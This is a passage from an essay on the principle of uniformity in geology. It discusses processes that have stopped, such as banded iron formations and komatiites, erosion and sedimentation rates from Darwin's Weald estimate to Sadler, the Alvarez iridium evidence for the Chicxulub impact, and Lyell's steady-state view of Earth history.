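Whewell also granted that geologists should not assume catastrophes arbitrarily, and wanted them to suppose past causes "as similar to existing causes, and as dissimilar" as the effects required. He and Herschel could therefore agree that geologists should start with known causes, but they differed over how readily to abandon them. Ruse traces their opposite verdicts on Lyell to Herschel's empiricism and Whewell's rationalism. Whewell's position is stronger where the known causes fit badly, because a bad fit is evidence that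 the list of known causes is incomplete.

### Processes that have stopped

A process can disappear from the Earth without any change in the laws of nature, because what Simpson called the configuration of matter keeps changing. Erosion cuts valleys in some landscapes and wears them away in others, depending on the slopes, the rainfall and the height of the land above the sea. Simpson concluded that past processes could have worked like present ones only to the extent that past configurations resembled the present one in essential features.

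Frodeman makes a similar complaint about actualism, that the present is "too small a window into the past" to supply a match for everything. Shallow seas once covered the interiors of whole continents, and nothing on that scale exists today. But a geologist can often match parts of a past environment even when she can't match the whole. Waves and tides still move sand in shallow water, so she can interpret a rippled sandstone from one of these seas.

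Banded iron formations are a harder case. These are thick deposits in which layers rich in iron alternate with layers of silica, and they supply most of the world's iron ore. Most of them are more than 1.8 billion years old, with a brief return about 700 million years ago, and no ocean is depositing them now. The chemistry is ordinary. Iron dissolves in water that contains no oxygen, and when it meets oxygen it turns to rust and sinks:

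$$4\,\mathrm{Fe}^{2+} + \mathrm{O}_2 + 10\,\mathrm{H_2O} \rightarrow 4\,\mathrm{Fe(OH)_3} + 8\,\mathrm{H}^+$$

The same reaction turns streams orange below old mines. In today's oxygen-rich seas, it removes iron close to where the iron enters the water. The early oceans contained almost no oxygen, so dissolved iron could build up and spread over great distances before it settled. The reaction still occurs, but it no longer builds iron formations because those ocean conditions are gone.

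Geologists still disagree about what turned the iron to rust. Early photosynthetic microbes may have released the oxygen in the equation. Other bacteria can use sunlight to oxidise iron directly, without making oxygen, and ultraviolet light can oxidise it without microbes. Lake Matano in Indonesia is a partial match, because its deep water is rich in dissolved iron and has no oxygen, but no banded iron formation is forming there. Light-using bacteria live near the top of that deep layer, where researchers can study them.

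Komatiites are lavas that no volcano has erupted in human history. Nearly all of them are more than 2.5 billion years old, although those on Gorgona Island, off Colombia, are about 90 million years old. They contain far more magnesium than ordinary basalt. In laboratory furnaces, dry rock of this composition becomes fully liquid only at around 1,600°C, several hundred degrees hotter than Hawaiian lava.

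Geologists can still tell that komatiites flowed as liquid. Many contain long, blade-like crystals, which grow when a very hot melt cools quickly, and some have the rounded "pillow" shapes that lava forms under water today. Geologists usually explain komatiites by a mantle that was once hotter, which invokes the cooling globe that Herschel excluded as an explanation of climate. Some petrologists have argued that water in the rock let it melt at a lower temperature. However, water-rich magma normally froths as it nears the surface, and most komatiites contain few bubbles. This favours a hotter source for most of them, though they may have contained a little water.

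A missing modern match may also mean that geologists haven't looked hard enough at the present. Simpson's example in 1963 was the formation of nappes, the great sheets of rock that slid over one another to build the Alps, which he thought had apparently stopped, at least in its old form. Satellite measurements have since shown India pushing into Asia by several centimetres a year, and sheets of rock are still sliding over one another along the front of the Himalayas. Hot springs on the deep-sea floor, which many geologists think supplied much of the iron for the banded formations, were unknown until 1977. Both examples support Whewell's warning about how little geologists knew of causes, although the causes they had missed are still acting today.

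### When plate tectonics began

Plate tectonics produces most of today's mountains, earthquakes and volcanoes. The Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that move separately, and old ocean floor sinks back into the mantle where plates meet, in a process called subduction. Proposed dates for the start of this system range from more than 4 billion years ago to less than 1 billion.

In 2005 the geologist Robert Stern argued that the modern style of subduction began within the last billion years or so. He based this on gaps in the older record of traces that subduction leaves today. One such trace is blueschist, a rock that forms when ocean floor sinks quickly enough to reach high pressure while it is still cool. Geologists have found hardly any blueschist more than about 800 million years old.

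A hotter Earth might have had subduction without blueschist, which weakens this argument. The sinking rock would have been warmer and its composition somewhat different, so other minerals would have formed instead. If so, the absence of old blueschist is nearly as probable with early subduction as without it, and the likelihood ratio is close to one.

In 2020, Alec Brenner and colleagues reported evidence of early crustal movement from lavas in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and geologists can use that direction to work out the latitude at which it cooled. The Pilbara lavas indicated that this block of crust had drifted at an average of at least 2.5 centimetres a year between about 3.35 and 3.18 billion years ago, which is about as fast as many plates move now. But the movement of one block does not establish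 that several plates were moving independently, or that ocean floor was sinking between them.

In 2023, John Tarduno and colleagues reached a different conclusion about an earlier period. They measured magnetism in zircon crystals from South Africa and Western Australia. The strength of Earth's magnetic field depends on latitude, and the strength recorded in the crystals barely changed between 3.9 and 3.4 billion years ago. They inferred that the crust had stayed at the same latitudes, as part of a single unbroken shell. Other researchers doubt that crystals this old have kept their original magnetism. If both teams are right, movement began sometime between the periods they studied.

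Some geologists have looked to chemistry for evidence that subduction began earlier. Continental crust contains less niobium, a rare metal, than its other trace elements would suggest. Subduction produces this shortage today, so geologists had often treated it in very old material as a sign of subduction. In 2025 the geochemist Simon Turner and colleagues calculated that the planet's first crust would have had the same shortage without subduction. When the young Earth was molten and poor in oxygen, niobium would have joined the metal that sank to form the core, leaving less of it in the rock above.

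This undermines a standard actualist inference at the stage where the geologist checks for other causes. A survey of modern processes would not have led her to consider core formation, because it finished more than 4 billion years ago. The geochemists identified it as a possible cause from how niobium behaves in the laboratory and what the early Earth was probably like, as Simpson's distinction would suggest. Their calculation removes one reason for thinking that subduction started early, but it doesn't show that subduction started late.

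### Testing the present against the past

Geologists use present processes to infer past events. The philosopher Meghan Page argued in 2021 that they also use reconstructions of the past to test whether present processes are stable. People have been measuring most geological processes for a century or two at best, so they need evidence from the past to find out whether a process has always behaved as it does now.

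Tides, for example, slow the Earth's rotation, so days should once have been shorter and each year should have had more of them. Many living corals add a fine growth line each day, and the lines vary with the seasons. In 1963 the palaeontologist John Wells counted about 400 lines per year in corals that were roughly 380 million years old. A year lasts about 8,766 hours, and there is no sign that this has changed much, so a year of 400 days gives a day of about 21.9 hours.

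The day has therefore lengthened by about 2.1 hours (7,500 seconds) in 380 million years, an average of 2 milliseconds per century. Ancient records of eclipses, which depend on how far the Earth had turned by a given date, give about 1.8 milliseconds per century over the last 2,700 years. The two figures are close despite coming from very different evidence, so the tides seem to have braked the Earth for at least 380 million years in roughly the way they do now.

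The agreement fails much further back in time. The same tides push the Moon away from the Earth, currently by 3.8 centimetres a year. If they had always been as effective as they are today, the Moon would have been touching the Earth about 1.5 billion years ago, yet astronauts brought back Moon rocks more than 4 billion years old. The tides must have been much weaker for most of that time. The usual explanation is that the present shape of the oceans happens to amplify them. Without a reconstruction of the Moon's history, nobody measuring today's tides would have had reason to think them unusual.

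It would be circular for a geologist to use a modern process to reconstruct the past and then cite that reconstruction as proof that the process was stable. Wells assumed that ancient corals grew like living ones but assumed nothing about tides, so his count could have disagreed with the astronomers' figure. His assumption about corals needs a separate test against some other record of the length of the day.

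### How much room to leave for an unknown cause

Geologists can still favor known causes by giving them a higher prior probability, because these causes certainly exist and have already explained many rocks. Unknown causes get a lower prior, but it must be above zero, because no evidence could raise a probability of zero.

Suppose that a geologist finds a strange deposit and gives a 99 per cent prior probability to some known process and 1 per cent to an unknown one. She works out that the known processes would leave a deposit like this only once in 2,000 cases. If an unknown process would leave one once in 10 cases, Bayes' rule gives

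$$P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{deposit}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.0005} \approx 0.67$$

An unknown process is now the better bet, at 67 per cent, although she started out strongly against it.

But the figure of 1 in 10 is hard to defend. "Some unknown process" could have left almost anything, so the probability that it would leave this particular deposit should be small. If she puts it at 1 in 1,000, the answer falls to about 2 per cent. A strange deposit is therefore little evidence for an unspecified process. The hypothesis becomes a serious alternative once somebody describes a particular process and works out what it would leave behind, as petrologists did when they melted komatiite in a furnace.

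The starting figure of 1 per cent should also depend on the age of the rock. Ten million years ago the air, the oceans and the heat of the mantle were much as they are now, so a process with no modern counterpart would be surprising. Three billion years ago all three were very different, so a geologist who starts at 1 per cent for younger rocks has good reason to start higher for rocks of that age.

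## Uniformity of rate

Once a geologist has worked out what process made a deposit, she may want to know how long it took. If mud settles on a lake floor at 2 millimetres a year today, and she assumes that it always has, 10 metres of the same mud represent 5,000 years. She can do the same for erosion, using the distance a cliff has retreated instead of the thickness of the mud:

$$t = \frac{d}{r}$$

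Here *t* is the time, *d* is the thickness or distance, and *r* is the rate. She can measure *d* with a tape, but *r* usually comes from a few years or centuries of observation. In 1893 the American geologist Warren Upham reported a calculation of this kind by Archibald Geikie, who had used known rates of deposition to date all the layered rocks in the Earth's crust. Geikie's answer was between 73 million and 680 million years. Present rates differ so much from place to place that the range is this wide even if rates have not changed over time.

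### Darwin and the Weald

In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin applied the method to the Weald, a region of southern England between two lines of chalk hills, the North Downs and the South Downs. The rock layers in the two lines match, so a dome of rock must once have joined them. Darwin asked how long the sea would have needed to wear it away.

The Downs are about 22 miles apart, and the missing rock was about 1,100 feet thick on average. Darwin assumed that the sea cuts back a 500-foot cliff by one inch a century. Since 22 miles is 1,393,920 inches, a cliff of that height would take 139,392,000 years to retreat the whole way. He also assumed that a taller cliff retreats more slowly in proportion, because the waves have more rock to remove:

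$$1{,}393{,}920 \times 100 \times \frac{1{,}100}{500} = 306{,}662{,}400 \text{ years}$$

He rounded this to 300 million years. He thought the true figure was probably far higher, because the Weald might have spent long periods as dry land or too deep under water for waves to reach it.

The distance and the thickness were reasonable, but Darwin had no measurement of the rate and said so. He defended an inch a century as an "ample allowance", arguing that the sea never attacks a long coast everywhere at once and that hard lumps of fallen rock protect the foot of a cliff.

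A critic in the *Saturday Review* attacked Darwin's estimate within weeks. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *How old is the earth?* describes how Darwin then backed away from it. In the second edition, he suggested that a rate of two or three inches a century might be safer, which reduced the estimate to 150 million or 100 million years. In a note to the American edition, he admitted that he had not allowed enough for the soft rock under the chalk, or for the sea wearing away both sides of the bay at once, and called himself "rash and unguarded". Darwin later proposed leaving the argument out. The geologist Joseph Beete Jukes objected, but the calculation does not appear in the 1866 edition. By then the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was arguing that the whole Earth might be no older than 100 or 200 million years.

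Darwin had also chosen the wrong process, erosion by waves. In a later edition of *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection* he accepted the observation of the geologists Andrew Ramsay and William Whitaker that sea cliffs cut across several rock formations, while each of the long ridges in the Weald follows a single one. The ridges were therefore not old coastlines, and rain and streams must have done much of the erosion. Even an exact measurement of how fast waves wear away chalk would have given the wrong age.

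The Cretaceous period, when the chalk formed, ended about 66 million years ago, so Darwin's estimate of 300 million years since the later part of that period is several times too long. His rate of cliff retreat, an inch a century, now looks extremely slow. *Cosmogenic exposure dating reveals limited long-term variability in erosion* estimates that a sandstone cliff in North Yorkshire has retreated by about 4.5 centimetres a year, nearly 180 times Darwin's figure, though the rock is different.

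The Yorkshire cliff seems to have kept up this pace for 7,000 years, so a constant rate is not always a bad assumption. But some chalk cliffs on England's south coast have retreated about 4 to 16 times faster in historical times than their average since the last ice age, according to *Sea-level rise will likely accelerate rock coast cliff retreat rates*. A geologist who projected the historical rate backwards there would underestimate the time the erosion took, whereas Darwin overestimated it.

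### Why longer measurements give slower rates

In 1981 the geologist Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 published rates of sediment accumulation. The fastest was at least a hundred billion times the slowest. Much of this variation arose because rates measured over longer periods tended to be lower. Sadler attributed this mainly to sediment arriving unsteadily, with interruptions, although compaction and measurement error also contributed.

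A hypothetical river plain shows how this happens. Once a century, a flood lays down 10 centimetres of mud in a single day. Over 10,000 years the floods bring 10 metres of mud, but then the river shifts its course and strips 9 metres away. Although the river behaves in the same way throughout, mud accumulates at a rate equivalent to 36.5 metres a year during a flood, 1 millimetre a year averaged over a century, and only 0.1 millimetres a year averaged over 10,000 years.

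If a geologist dated 100 metres of old mud using the rate at which mud accumulated over the last century, she would get 100,000 years instead of the correct million.

Sadler also used the ratio of long-term to short-term rates to estimate how complete a pile of sediment is. On this plain, the rate over 10,000 years is a tenth of the rate over a century, so only about one century in ten has left any mud. Fewer than three days in a million have left any.

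The American geologist Joseph Barrell had explained such gaps in 1917. Sediment can build up only to a certain level, which he called baselevel, before waves or floods carry it away. Clastic Detritus' *Theoretical Stratigraphy #2* (2008), a post on a geology blog, describes how Barrell drew baselevel as a curve that combined three rhythms of rise and fall, each faster than the last. Sediment accumulated and survived only in the short periods when the combined curve was rising to new heights. In Barrell's example, the rock recorded only a sixth of the elapsed time. He thought that real curves would be less regular and contain more rhythms.

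*The emptiness of the stratigraphic record* (2014) similarly argues that the gaps in a pile of rock may represent more time than the rock itself. At the rates at which sediment builds up in rivers and shallow seas today, comparable ancient deposits could have formed in a fraction of the time available.

Some of the fall in measured rates comes from how people measure. McShea and Raup (1986) objected that the rates in the geological literature are too biased to support estimates of completeness. *The human impact on North American erosion, sediment transfer, and storage* notes that researchers may prefer to measure sediment where an unusual amount is arriving and neglect quiet periods.

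Another problem affects methods that always measure the same thickness. A technique that records how long erosion takes to remove 60 centimetres of rock might give 600 years in one valley and 60,000 in another. The faster rate is then measured over the shorter time, so a graph of rate against time for many such valleys would slope steeply downwards even if each had eroded steadily. *Limits to timescale dependence in erosion rates* therefore separates this effect from two others, the removal of earlier deposits and the failure to observe rare events.

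Geologists can check whether a rate has really changed by comparing measurements over similar lengths of time. *Coastal sedimentation across North America doubled in the 20th century* reports that average accumulation after 1950 was more than double the earlier average at every site studied. The measurements each covered years or decades, so longer gaps in the older sediment probably don't explain the difference.

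### Ager's storms and floods

The British geologist Derek Ager thought that many of his colleagues had not accepted what these gaps implied. In *The Nature of the Stratigraphical Record* (1973), he compared the history of any one part of the Earth to the life of a soldier, which consists of "long periods of boredom and short periods of terror" (quoted in Today in Science History). A storm can deposit a thick layer of sand in a few hours. Very little sediment may settle in the quiet years that follow, and the next storm may remove it.

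In *The New Catastrophism* (1993), Ager later gave the example of upright fossil trees in the British Coal Measures, which he took to be about 1,000 metres thick and to have formed in about 10 million years. At a constant rate, sediment would have needed 100,000 years to bury a tree 10 metres tall, and the tree would have rotted long before that. But if sediment had always accumulated fast enough to bury the tree in ten years, the Coal Measures would be 10,000 kilometres thick. Sediment must therefore have accumulated very fast at some times, and at others accumulated slowly, stopped accumulating or washed away.

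The trees are good evidence against a constant rate, but they don't show how violent the fast episodes were. A sinking delta and a series of ordinary river floods could bury a tree within a few years. Ager's argument requires events that are rare at a particular place, but most of them could still be well within human experience.

Rare events are also more likely to leave a lasting deposit. Ager compared the rock record to a newspaper that arrives only on Saturdays, leaving its reader to think nothing happens on other days. *The Never-Ageing Ager* applies this to fossil burrows in storm deposits, which may record what animals did under unusual conditions but not how they normally lived. Given this bias, Ager could be right about which events left the rocks even if most sediment moved on ordinary days.

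### How much work each event does

In 1960 Gordon Wolman and John Miller offered what is probably the best defence of gradualism. A huge flood moves far more sediment than an ordinary one but happens far less often, so they compared the two by multiplying the work an event does by how often it occurs.

Flows of intermediate size tend to move the most sediment in total, because very small flows, though common, are too weak to move much, and very large ones are too rare to add much to the total. According to the University of Regina's *Geography 423* course notes, Wolman and Miller found that these intermediate flows carry at least half of all the sediment that rivers transport. Wolman and Miller illustrated the idea with a wood-cutting contest between a dwarf who works steadily but slowly, a giant who sleeps most of the time, and a man of ordinary size, who cuts the most.

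Their argument relies on large events becoming rare quickly enough. They assumed that the sizes of floods roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the flow has a bell-shaped curve. Suppose also that the sediment moving on a given day is proportional to the flow raised to the power *b*. Then the flows larger than *Q*<sub>½</sub> carry exactly half of the sediment, where

$$Q_{1/2} = m\,e^{b\sigma^2}$$

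Here *m* is the median daily flow, and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the flow, a measure of the river's variability. If *b* is 2 and σ is 0.5, flow exceeds this level on about 58 days a year, so common events do half the work. If σ is 2, flow exceeds this level on about one day in 86 years. Wolman and Miller's method can therefore show that rare floods matter more than common flows if a river is variable enough.

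Rare extremes dominate when the work done by each event rises faster than its frequency falls. In the table below, each kind of flood is ten times rarer than the one above it and moves five times as much sediment in River A and twenty times as much in River B. Flows smaller than those listed move no sediment in either river.

| Type of flood | Number in 1,000 years | River A: tonnes per flood | River A: total tonnes | River B: tonnes per flood | River B: total tonnes |
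|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yearly | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ten-year | 100 | 5 | 500 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Hundred-year | 10 | 25 | 250 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Thousand-year | 1 | 125 | 125 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Yearly floods move 53 per cent of the sediment in River A. In River B, a single flood moves 53 per cent.

Suppose someone watches each river for 50 years and sees 50 yearly floods and 5 ten-year floods, but nothing larger. She will measure an average of 1.5 tonnes a year in River A, where the true long-term average is about 1.9, and 3 tonnes a year in River B, where it is 15. Fifty years is long enough for a fair estimate in River A but far too short in River B. She can't tell from her measurements alone which kind of river she is watching, because she would have to assume how the trend continues for larger floods.

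Geologists can look for the missing floods by measuring erosion over a longer period. Cosmic rays produce a rare isotope, beryllium-10, in quartz near the Earth's surface. Where erosion is slow, the quartz stays near the surface for longer and accumulates more of it. *Alkalinity responses to climate warming destabilise the Earth's thermostat* explains that beryllium-10 in river sand can give an average erosion rate over hundreds to tens of thousands of years, including rare large events. The method assumes that the landscape has been losing quartz gradually, so it does not suit land that was recently under a glacier. In some river basins the beryllium-10 and modern sediment measurements agree, but in others short measurements can seriously underestimate the long-term rate.

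Wolman and Miller also treated the shape of a landscape separately from the total amount of material moved. A single flood might cut a gorge that ordinary flows could never have started, even if those flows carry more sediment over the following thousand years. Their result supports gradualism about how much sediment many rivers move, but leaves open which events made particular landforms.

### The iridium clock

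In the late 1970s the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, all at Berkeley, wanted to find out how long a layer of clay had taken to form. The layer, near Gubbio in central Italy, is about 1 centimetre thick and lies between the last limestone of the Cretaceous and the first limestone of the Tertiary, the period that followed. Tiny shelled organisms that are common in the limestone below disappear abruptly at the clay, and the dinosaurs died out at around the same time.

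They planned to use iridium as a clock. The Earth's crust has very little of this metal, probably because most of it sank into the core. Luis Alvarez, in *Mass extinctions caused by large bolide impacts*, put the concentration in the crust at one ten-thousandth of that in meteorites. Fine meteorite dust falls on the Earth all the time, so if it falls at a steady rate,

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{iridium in each square centimetre of the layer}}{\text{iridium arriving on each square centimetre per year}}$$

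A layer that formed slowly should therefore contain more iridium than one of the same thickness that formed quickly.

In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) measured 28 elements in the Italian rocks by bombarding samples with neutrons and recording the gamma rays they gave off. Across the boundary, 27 of the elements varied in much the same way, but the 28th, iridium, rose to about 30 times its background level, from roughly 0.3 parts per billion in the clay fraction of the limestone to 9.1 in the boundary clay.

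If the clay had formed only because the limestone-making plankton had died, with mud still arriving at its normal rate, it would have taken about 5,000 years to form. But the clay contains thirty times the usual iridium. If the dust carrying the iridium had fallen steadily, the clay would have taken about 150,000 years, and mud would have had to arrive thirty times more slowly than usual throughout.

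Alvarez and colleagues considered whether ocean currents might have removed the clay while leaving the particles that carried the iridium. The currents would have needed exactly the right speed in both Italy and Denmark, at exactly the time of the extinctions and at no other time the team had sampled. The team called this too contrived, though they did not claim to have ruled it out completely.

They had gone to Denmark to check whether the result was limited to Italy. At Stevns Klint, a sea cliff south of Copenhagen, iridium in the boundary clay was about 160 times the background level. In New Zealand, it was about 20 times the level in the neighbouring limestone.

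Other explanations also failed. Two older clay layers from Gubbio had no detectable iridium, so the excess did not come simply from clay collecting the metal. Ordinary crustal rock contains so little iridium that supplying the excess would have taken enough rock to raise the levels of the other elements far more than the team observed. A sudden release of the sea's dissolved iridium would also have been too small, because even at the highest concentration the team's measurements allowed, a 100-metre column of modern seawater would hold only about a twentieth of the iridium in a centimetre of the Danish clay.

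The team also considered a nearby supernova. They calculated that it would have had to be within about a tenth of a light-year, and put the chance of such an explosion in the last 100 million years at about one in a billion. They still tested the idea by looking for plutonium-244. A supernova should have produced about one atom of it for every thousand atoms of iridium, but they found none, using a method that could have detected a tenth of that amount. The two stable isotopes of iridium also occurred in the same proportions as elsewhere in the solar system, to within about 1.5 per cent.

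### An asteroid and its crater

The team concluded that an asteroid had struck the Earth and thrown pulverised rock into the upper atmosphere. The dust would have blocked sunlight for several years, stopped photosynthesis and starved the animals that depended directly or indirectly on plants.

They estimated the asteroid's size in four ways. For the first, they multiplied the iridium in each square centimetre at Gubbio by the surface area of the Earth, then divided by the concentration of iridium in a common type of meteorite. This gave a mass of 74 billion tonnes. They assumed that only 22 per cent of the material had spread around the world, a figure taken from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and obtained an asteroid 6.6 kilometres across. The Danish clay had about ten times as much iridium, which raised the diameter to 14 kilometres.

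The second estimate, 10 kilometres, came from how often asteroids of various sizes hit the Earth. Astronomers and geologists thought asteroids had hit at a nearly constant average rate for a billion years, with one at least 10 kilometres across every 100 million years or so. That roughly matched the frequency of the five great extinctions of the previous 570 million years. The comparison assumes that impacts caused the other extinctions too, which weakens the evidence.

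For the third estimate, the team assumed that the boundary clay had fallen from the dust cloud, and calculated from its thickness that the asteroid was 7.5 kilometres across. For the fourth, they used the dimming of sunlight after Krakatoa, which showed only that an asteroid of roughly this size would have made the sky dark enough. The team's combined estimate was 10 kilometres, give or take 4.

An impact of this size should have left a crater about 200 kilometres wide. In 1980 geologists knew of only three craters at least 100 kilometres across, and none was a good match. There was also evidence against a sudden event, because the last dinosaur fossils in New Mexico seemed to come from a later magnetic period than the extinction of the plankton in Italy. The team predicted that this difference would prove mistaken. Geologists soon found the iridium layer in rocks formed on land, including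 in New Mexico, which connected the New Mexico and Italian records.

In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified the crater as Chicxulub, which is roughly 180 to 200 kilometres across and buried under the coast of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Geophysicists searching for oil had already detected it. *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico* gives its age as about 66 million years and describes the debris that the impact scattered around the region. Boundary layers much farther away contain quartz with microscopic damage from extreme pressure.

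*A seismically induced onshore surge deposit at the KPg boundary, North Dakota* describes some of this debris at Tanis, a site far inland. Researchers found small beads of glass, some preserved in amber, whose chemistry closely matches that of glass from Chicxulub. The deposit also contains shocked minerals, and the clay on top of it contains 3.8 parts per billion of iridium. The impact material is absent from the layers immediately below and above.

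The size estimate has also held up well. In *The breakup of a long-period comet is not a likely match*, Desch, Jackson and colleagues (2022) estimate from the size of the crater that the asteroid was about 10 kilometres across. They put the iridium in the worldwide layer at 200,000 to 280,000 tonnes. With the meteorite composition that the Alvarez team used, an object would have to be 7 to 8 kilometres across to supply that much, even if all its iridium had ended up in the layer.

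### Barrell's datum plane

Assuming that dust fell at a steady rate, the clay layer would have taken 150,000 years to form, whereas the Alvarez team argued that its dust settled within a few years. The assumption was still useful because it gave an expected amount of iridium, without which nobody could have said that the clay contained too much.

Barrell had described this way of using uniformity in his 1917 paper. He complained that uniformitarianism omitted or smoothed out the Earth's long rhythms. But he thought it could provide, in words that Dresow quotes, "a beginning for investigation" and a "datum plane" from which to measure how far conditions had risen or fallen. A datum plane is a reference level, such as mean sea level, from which surveyors can measure a mountain without supposing that the land is flat.

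A geologist can assume a constant rate if she has a way to find out whether it is wrong. The Alvarez team could test this assumption by comparing iridium with 27 other elements, the boundary clay with older clays, and the Italian site with sites in Denmark and New Zealand. They could have kept the assumption that dust always fell at the same rate by attributing their measurements to a strange ocean current, but that current would have had to act in several places at once and leave no other trace.

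Darwin chose an erosion rate of an inch a century for the Weald by judgement, and he had no independent date for the chalk to check the result against. When he changed the rate to three inches, the same calculation gave 100 million years. Geologists can now date volcanic ash and other minerals by radioactive decay, which does not depend on how fast the sea wears away a cliff.

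## Uniformity of state

A process can run at a constant rate and still change things in one direction, as a candle burning steadily keeps getting shorter. Lyell held that the Earth has no such overall trend. In his view, volcanoes and earthquakes raise land about as fast as rivers and waves remove it, so the planet is always changing but remains the same sort of planet.

If Lyell was right, a geologist could treat any long stretch of the Earth's history as representative of the rest. Tropical forest would return to northern Europe, and mammals, since they exist today, would always have existed somewhere.

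### Land, sea and the great year

Lyell saw from the columns at Pozzuoli that the same piece of land could sink and rise again. Chancellor adds that on his first visit, in 1828, Lyell did not notice that the site was sinking again. He learned this from an 1838 report and used it in later editions as further support. The bases of the columns have since come back out of the water.

Climate was harder to reconcile with uniformity of state, because Europe's older fossils pointed to a warmer past. Lyell argued that climate depends on where the land is, the theory that Herschel preferred to a cooling globe. Land near the poles collects snow and chills the air, while open sea there stays milder. Land in the tropics heats up strongly, and winds and currents carry the warmth away. A globe with most of its land near the equator would therefore be warm, and one with large polar continents would be cold.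 Since erosion and uplift keep rearranging the land, the climate would fluctuate about a mean.

Geologists could check some consequences of this theory. Lyell suggested that while Europe was warm, strata suggestive of a cooler climate might have formed in regions with more land. Darwin largely followed Lyell by 1835, but he rejected this suggestion in a notebook he kept in Chile that June. Lyell also pointed out that anyone who inferred past temperatures from fossil tree ferns was assuming that ancient ferns needed the same warmth as living ones.

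Lyell called a full swing of the climate a "great year", which might last millions of years. Chancellor notes that the name was misleading, because Lyell didn't mean that the swings were regular. Lyell thought that when the warmth returned, the genera of animals suited to it would return too, though not the same species. Corals might grow inside the Arctic Circle, and the iguanodon, a large plant-eating dinosaur, might reappear in the woods. The geologist Henry De la Beche drew a cartoon of this future in 1830, in which an ichthyosaur lectures other reptiles on a fossil human skull.

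### The missing mammals

The fossils also seemed to show progress. In the rocks then known, fish came before reptiles and reptiles before mammals, with humans last. Lyell replied that early mammals had existed but had left no fossils.

Bartholomew, in *Lyell and Evolution*, finds this argument in a letter of March 1827 to Gideon Mantell, who had described the iguanodon from Sussex. Lyell wrote that Mantell should not expect to find fossil birds there, since nobody had found the bones of water birds in the marl of the Scottish lakes where such birds live. He then concluded that mammals were alive when the coal formed. The first step is sensible, but the second doesn't follow, because a poor record can't show what is missing from it. Lyell added that a good fossil whale would matter more to theory than the iguanodon.

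In the 1850 edition of his *Principles*, Lyell warned geologists not to infer "too hastily" that mammals were absent from the ancient world. Most fossil-bearing rocks had formed under the sea, so the bones of land animals were bound to be scarce in them.

A few fossils supported Lyell. In 1814 small jaws turned up at Stonesfield, near Oxford, in rocks from the age of reptiles, and the French anatomist Georges Cuvier identified them as marsupial. Lyell claimed that one such mammal was as fatal to the idea of progress as several hundred would be. The geologist William Conybeare told him in 1841 that he surely could not let the "wretched little marsupials of Stonesfield" outweigh all the other evidence. Alfred Russel Wallace, who later arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, had a better answer. He wrote in a private notebook that progress requires only that some reptiles appeared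 before the first mammals. The Stonesfield jaws showed that mammals were older than people had thought, but not that they appeared before reptiles.

The strength of Lyell's argument depended on how many old rocks people had searched. Suppose that mammals had always existed, and that one in fifty suitable deposits preserves a recognisable mammal bone. If geologists search ten deposits from some early period, the chance that they find no mammals is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If they search 200, the chance is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. If no mammals existed then, the chance is 100 per cent in both cases. The likelihood ratio against Lyell rises from about 1.2 to about 57. In 1827 geologists knew little about the rocks below the coal, so his position was defensible then. The oldest mammals now known, or animals very close to them, are a little over 200 million years old, and the coal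 is more than 300 million years old.

Lyell did not apply the argument to humans. He accepted that the absence of human bones from old strata meant that people were a recent arrival, reasoning that people leave durable objects behind. Bartholomew calls this a double standard but grants that it was less arbitrary than it looks. Lyell thought that each species lasted a limited time, so he had some reason not to expect a living species in the oldest rocks.

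### Why Lyell held it

One of Lyell's reasons for believing in uniformity of state concerned time rather than fossils. In *Principles of Geology*, he asked readers to imagine a history of a great nation that squeezed two thousand years into one hundred. Wars would follow one another without a pause, and people would seem to build cities "merely to fall in ruins". He argued that geologists who gave the Earth too little time had exaggerated the violence of its past in the same way. This may explain why some of them saw a contrast with the present that wasn't there. But a longer timescale would not remove a real trend, such as a loss of heat.

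He also complained that the way other geologists used the cooling globe relieved them of any need to find out how heat spreads over the Earth's surface today. In 1830 he asked only that they first study the effects of changing geography. That is good actualist advice, but it is no reason to deny that the globe was also cooling.

The historian Martin Rudwick argued that Lyell thought a steady state followed from his principle of reasoning. If causes had always acted with their present energy, the Earth could have no overall direction. The candle example shows that this inference is mistaken, and Bartholomew doubts that Lyell made it. In an 1826 article, Lyell had already suggested that existing causes might explain the rocks, while accepting that life had progressed from simple forms to complex ones. He dropped the belief in progress the following year.

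Bartholomew attributes the change to Lyell's reading of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who argued that species change into other species. If animals had appeared in an ascending series that led through the apes to humans, somebody would eventually find a natural process connecting them. Denying the series let Lyell avoid the conclusion that humans descended from animals. In the letter about missing mammals, he told Mantell that Lamarck's argument would prove "that men may have come from the Ourang-Outang". In June 1859 he admitted in a private journal that this link between humans and animals had been the chief objection to the theory. Four years later he told Darwin that Lamarck's conclusion about humans had "fortified" him against the rest of the argument.

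The timing and Lyell's later admissions make this a good explanation of his views on life. But in 1827 he also told Mantell that Lamarck's theories had delighted him, and Bartholomew calls his own attempts to explain this "somewhat rickety". The admissions also came three decades later, when Lyell knew Darwin's conclusions. Chancellor traces Lyell's insistence on a steady state in general to his fear of ape ancestry, but that fear doesn't explain why he denied that the Earth was cooling, since a cooling Earth wouldn't threaten human dignity. Bartholomew treats the two questions separately, and suggests that Lyell disliked both transmutation and a cooling Earth because of a broader faith in a wisely designed universe.

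According to the abstract of a 2026 paper by the philosopher Bogdana Stamenković Jajčević, reproduced in Extinct's *Charles Lyell and the "Author of Nature"* (2026), Lyell thought that fire and water kept the inorganic world stable by acting alternately. He thought migration and the struggle to survive kept living things in balance. He also believed that when a changing landscape upset that balance, the "Author of nature" restored it by giving organisms the variations they needed.

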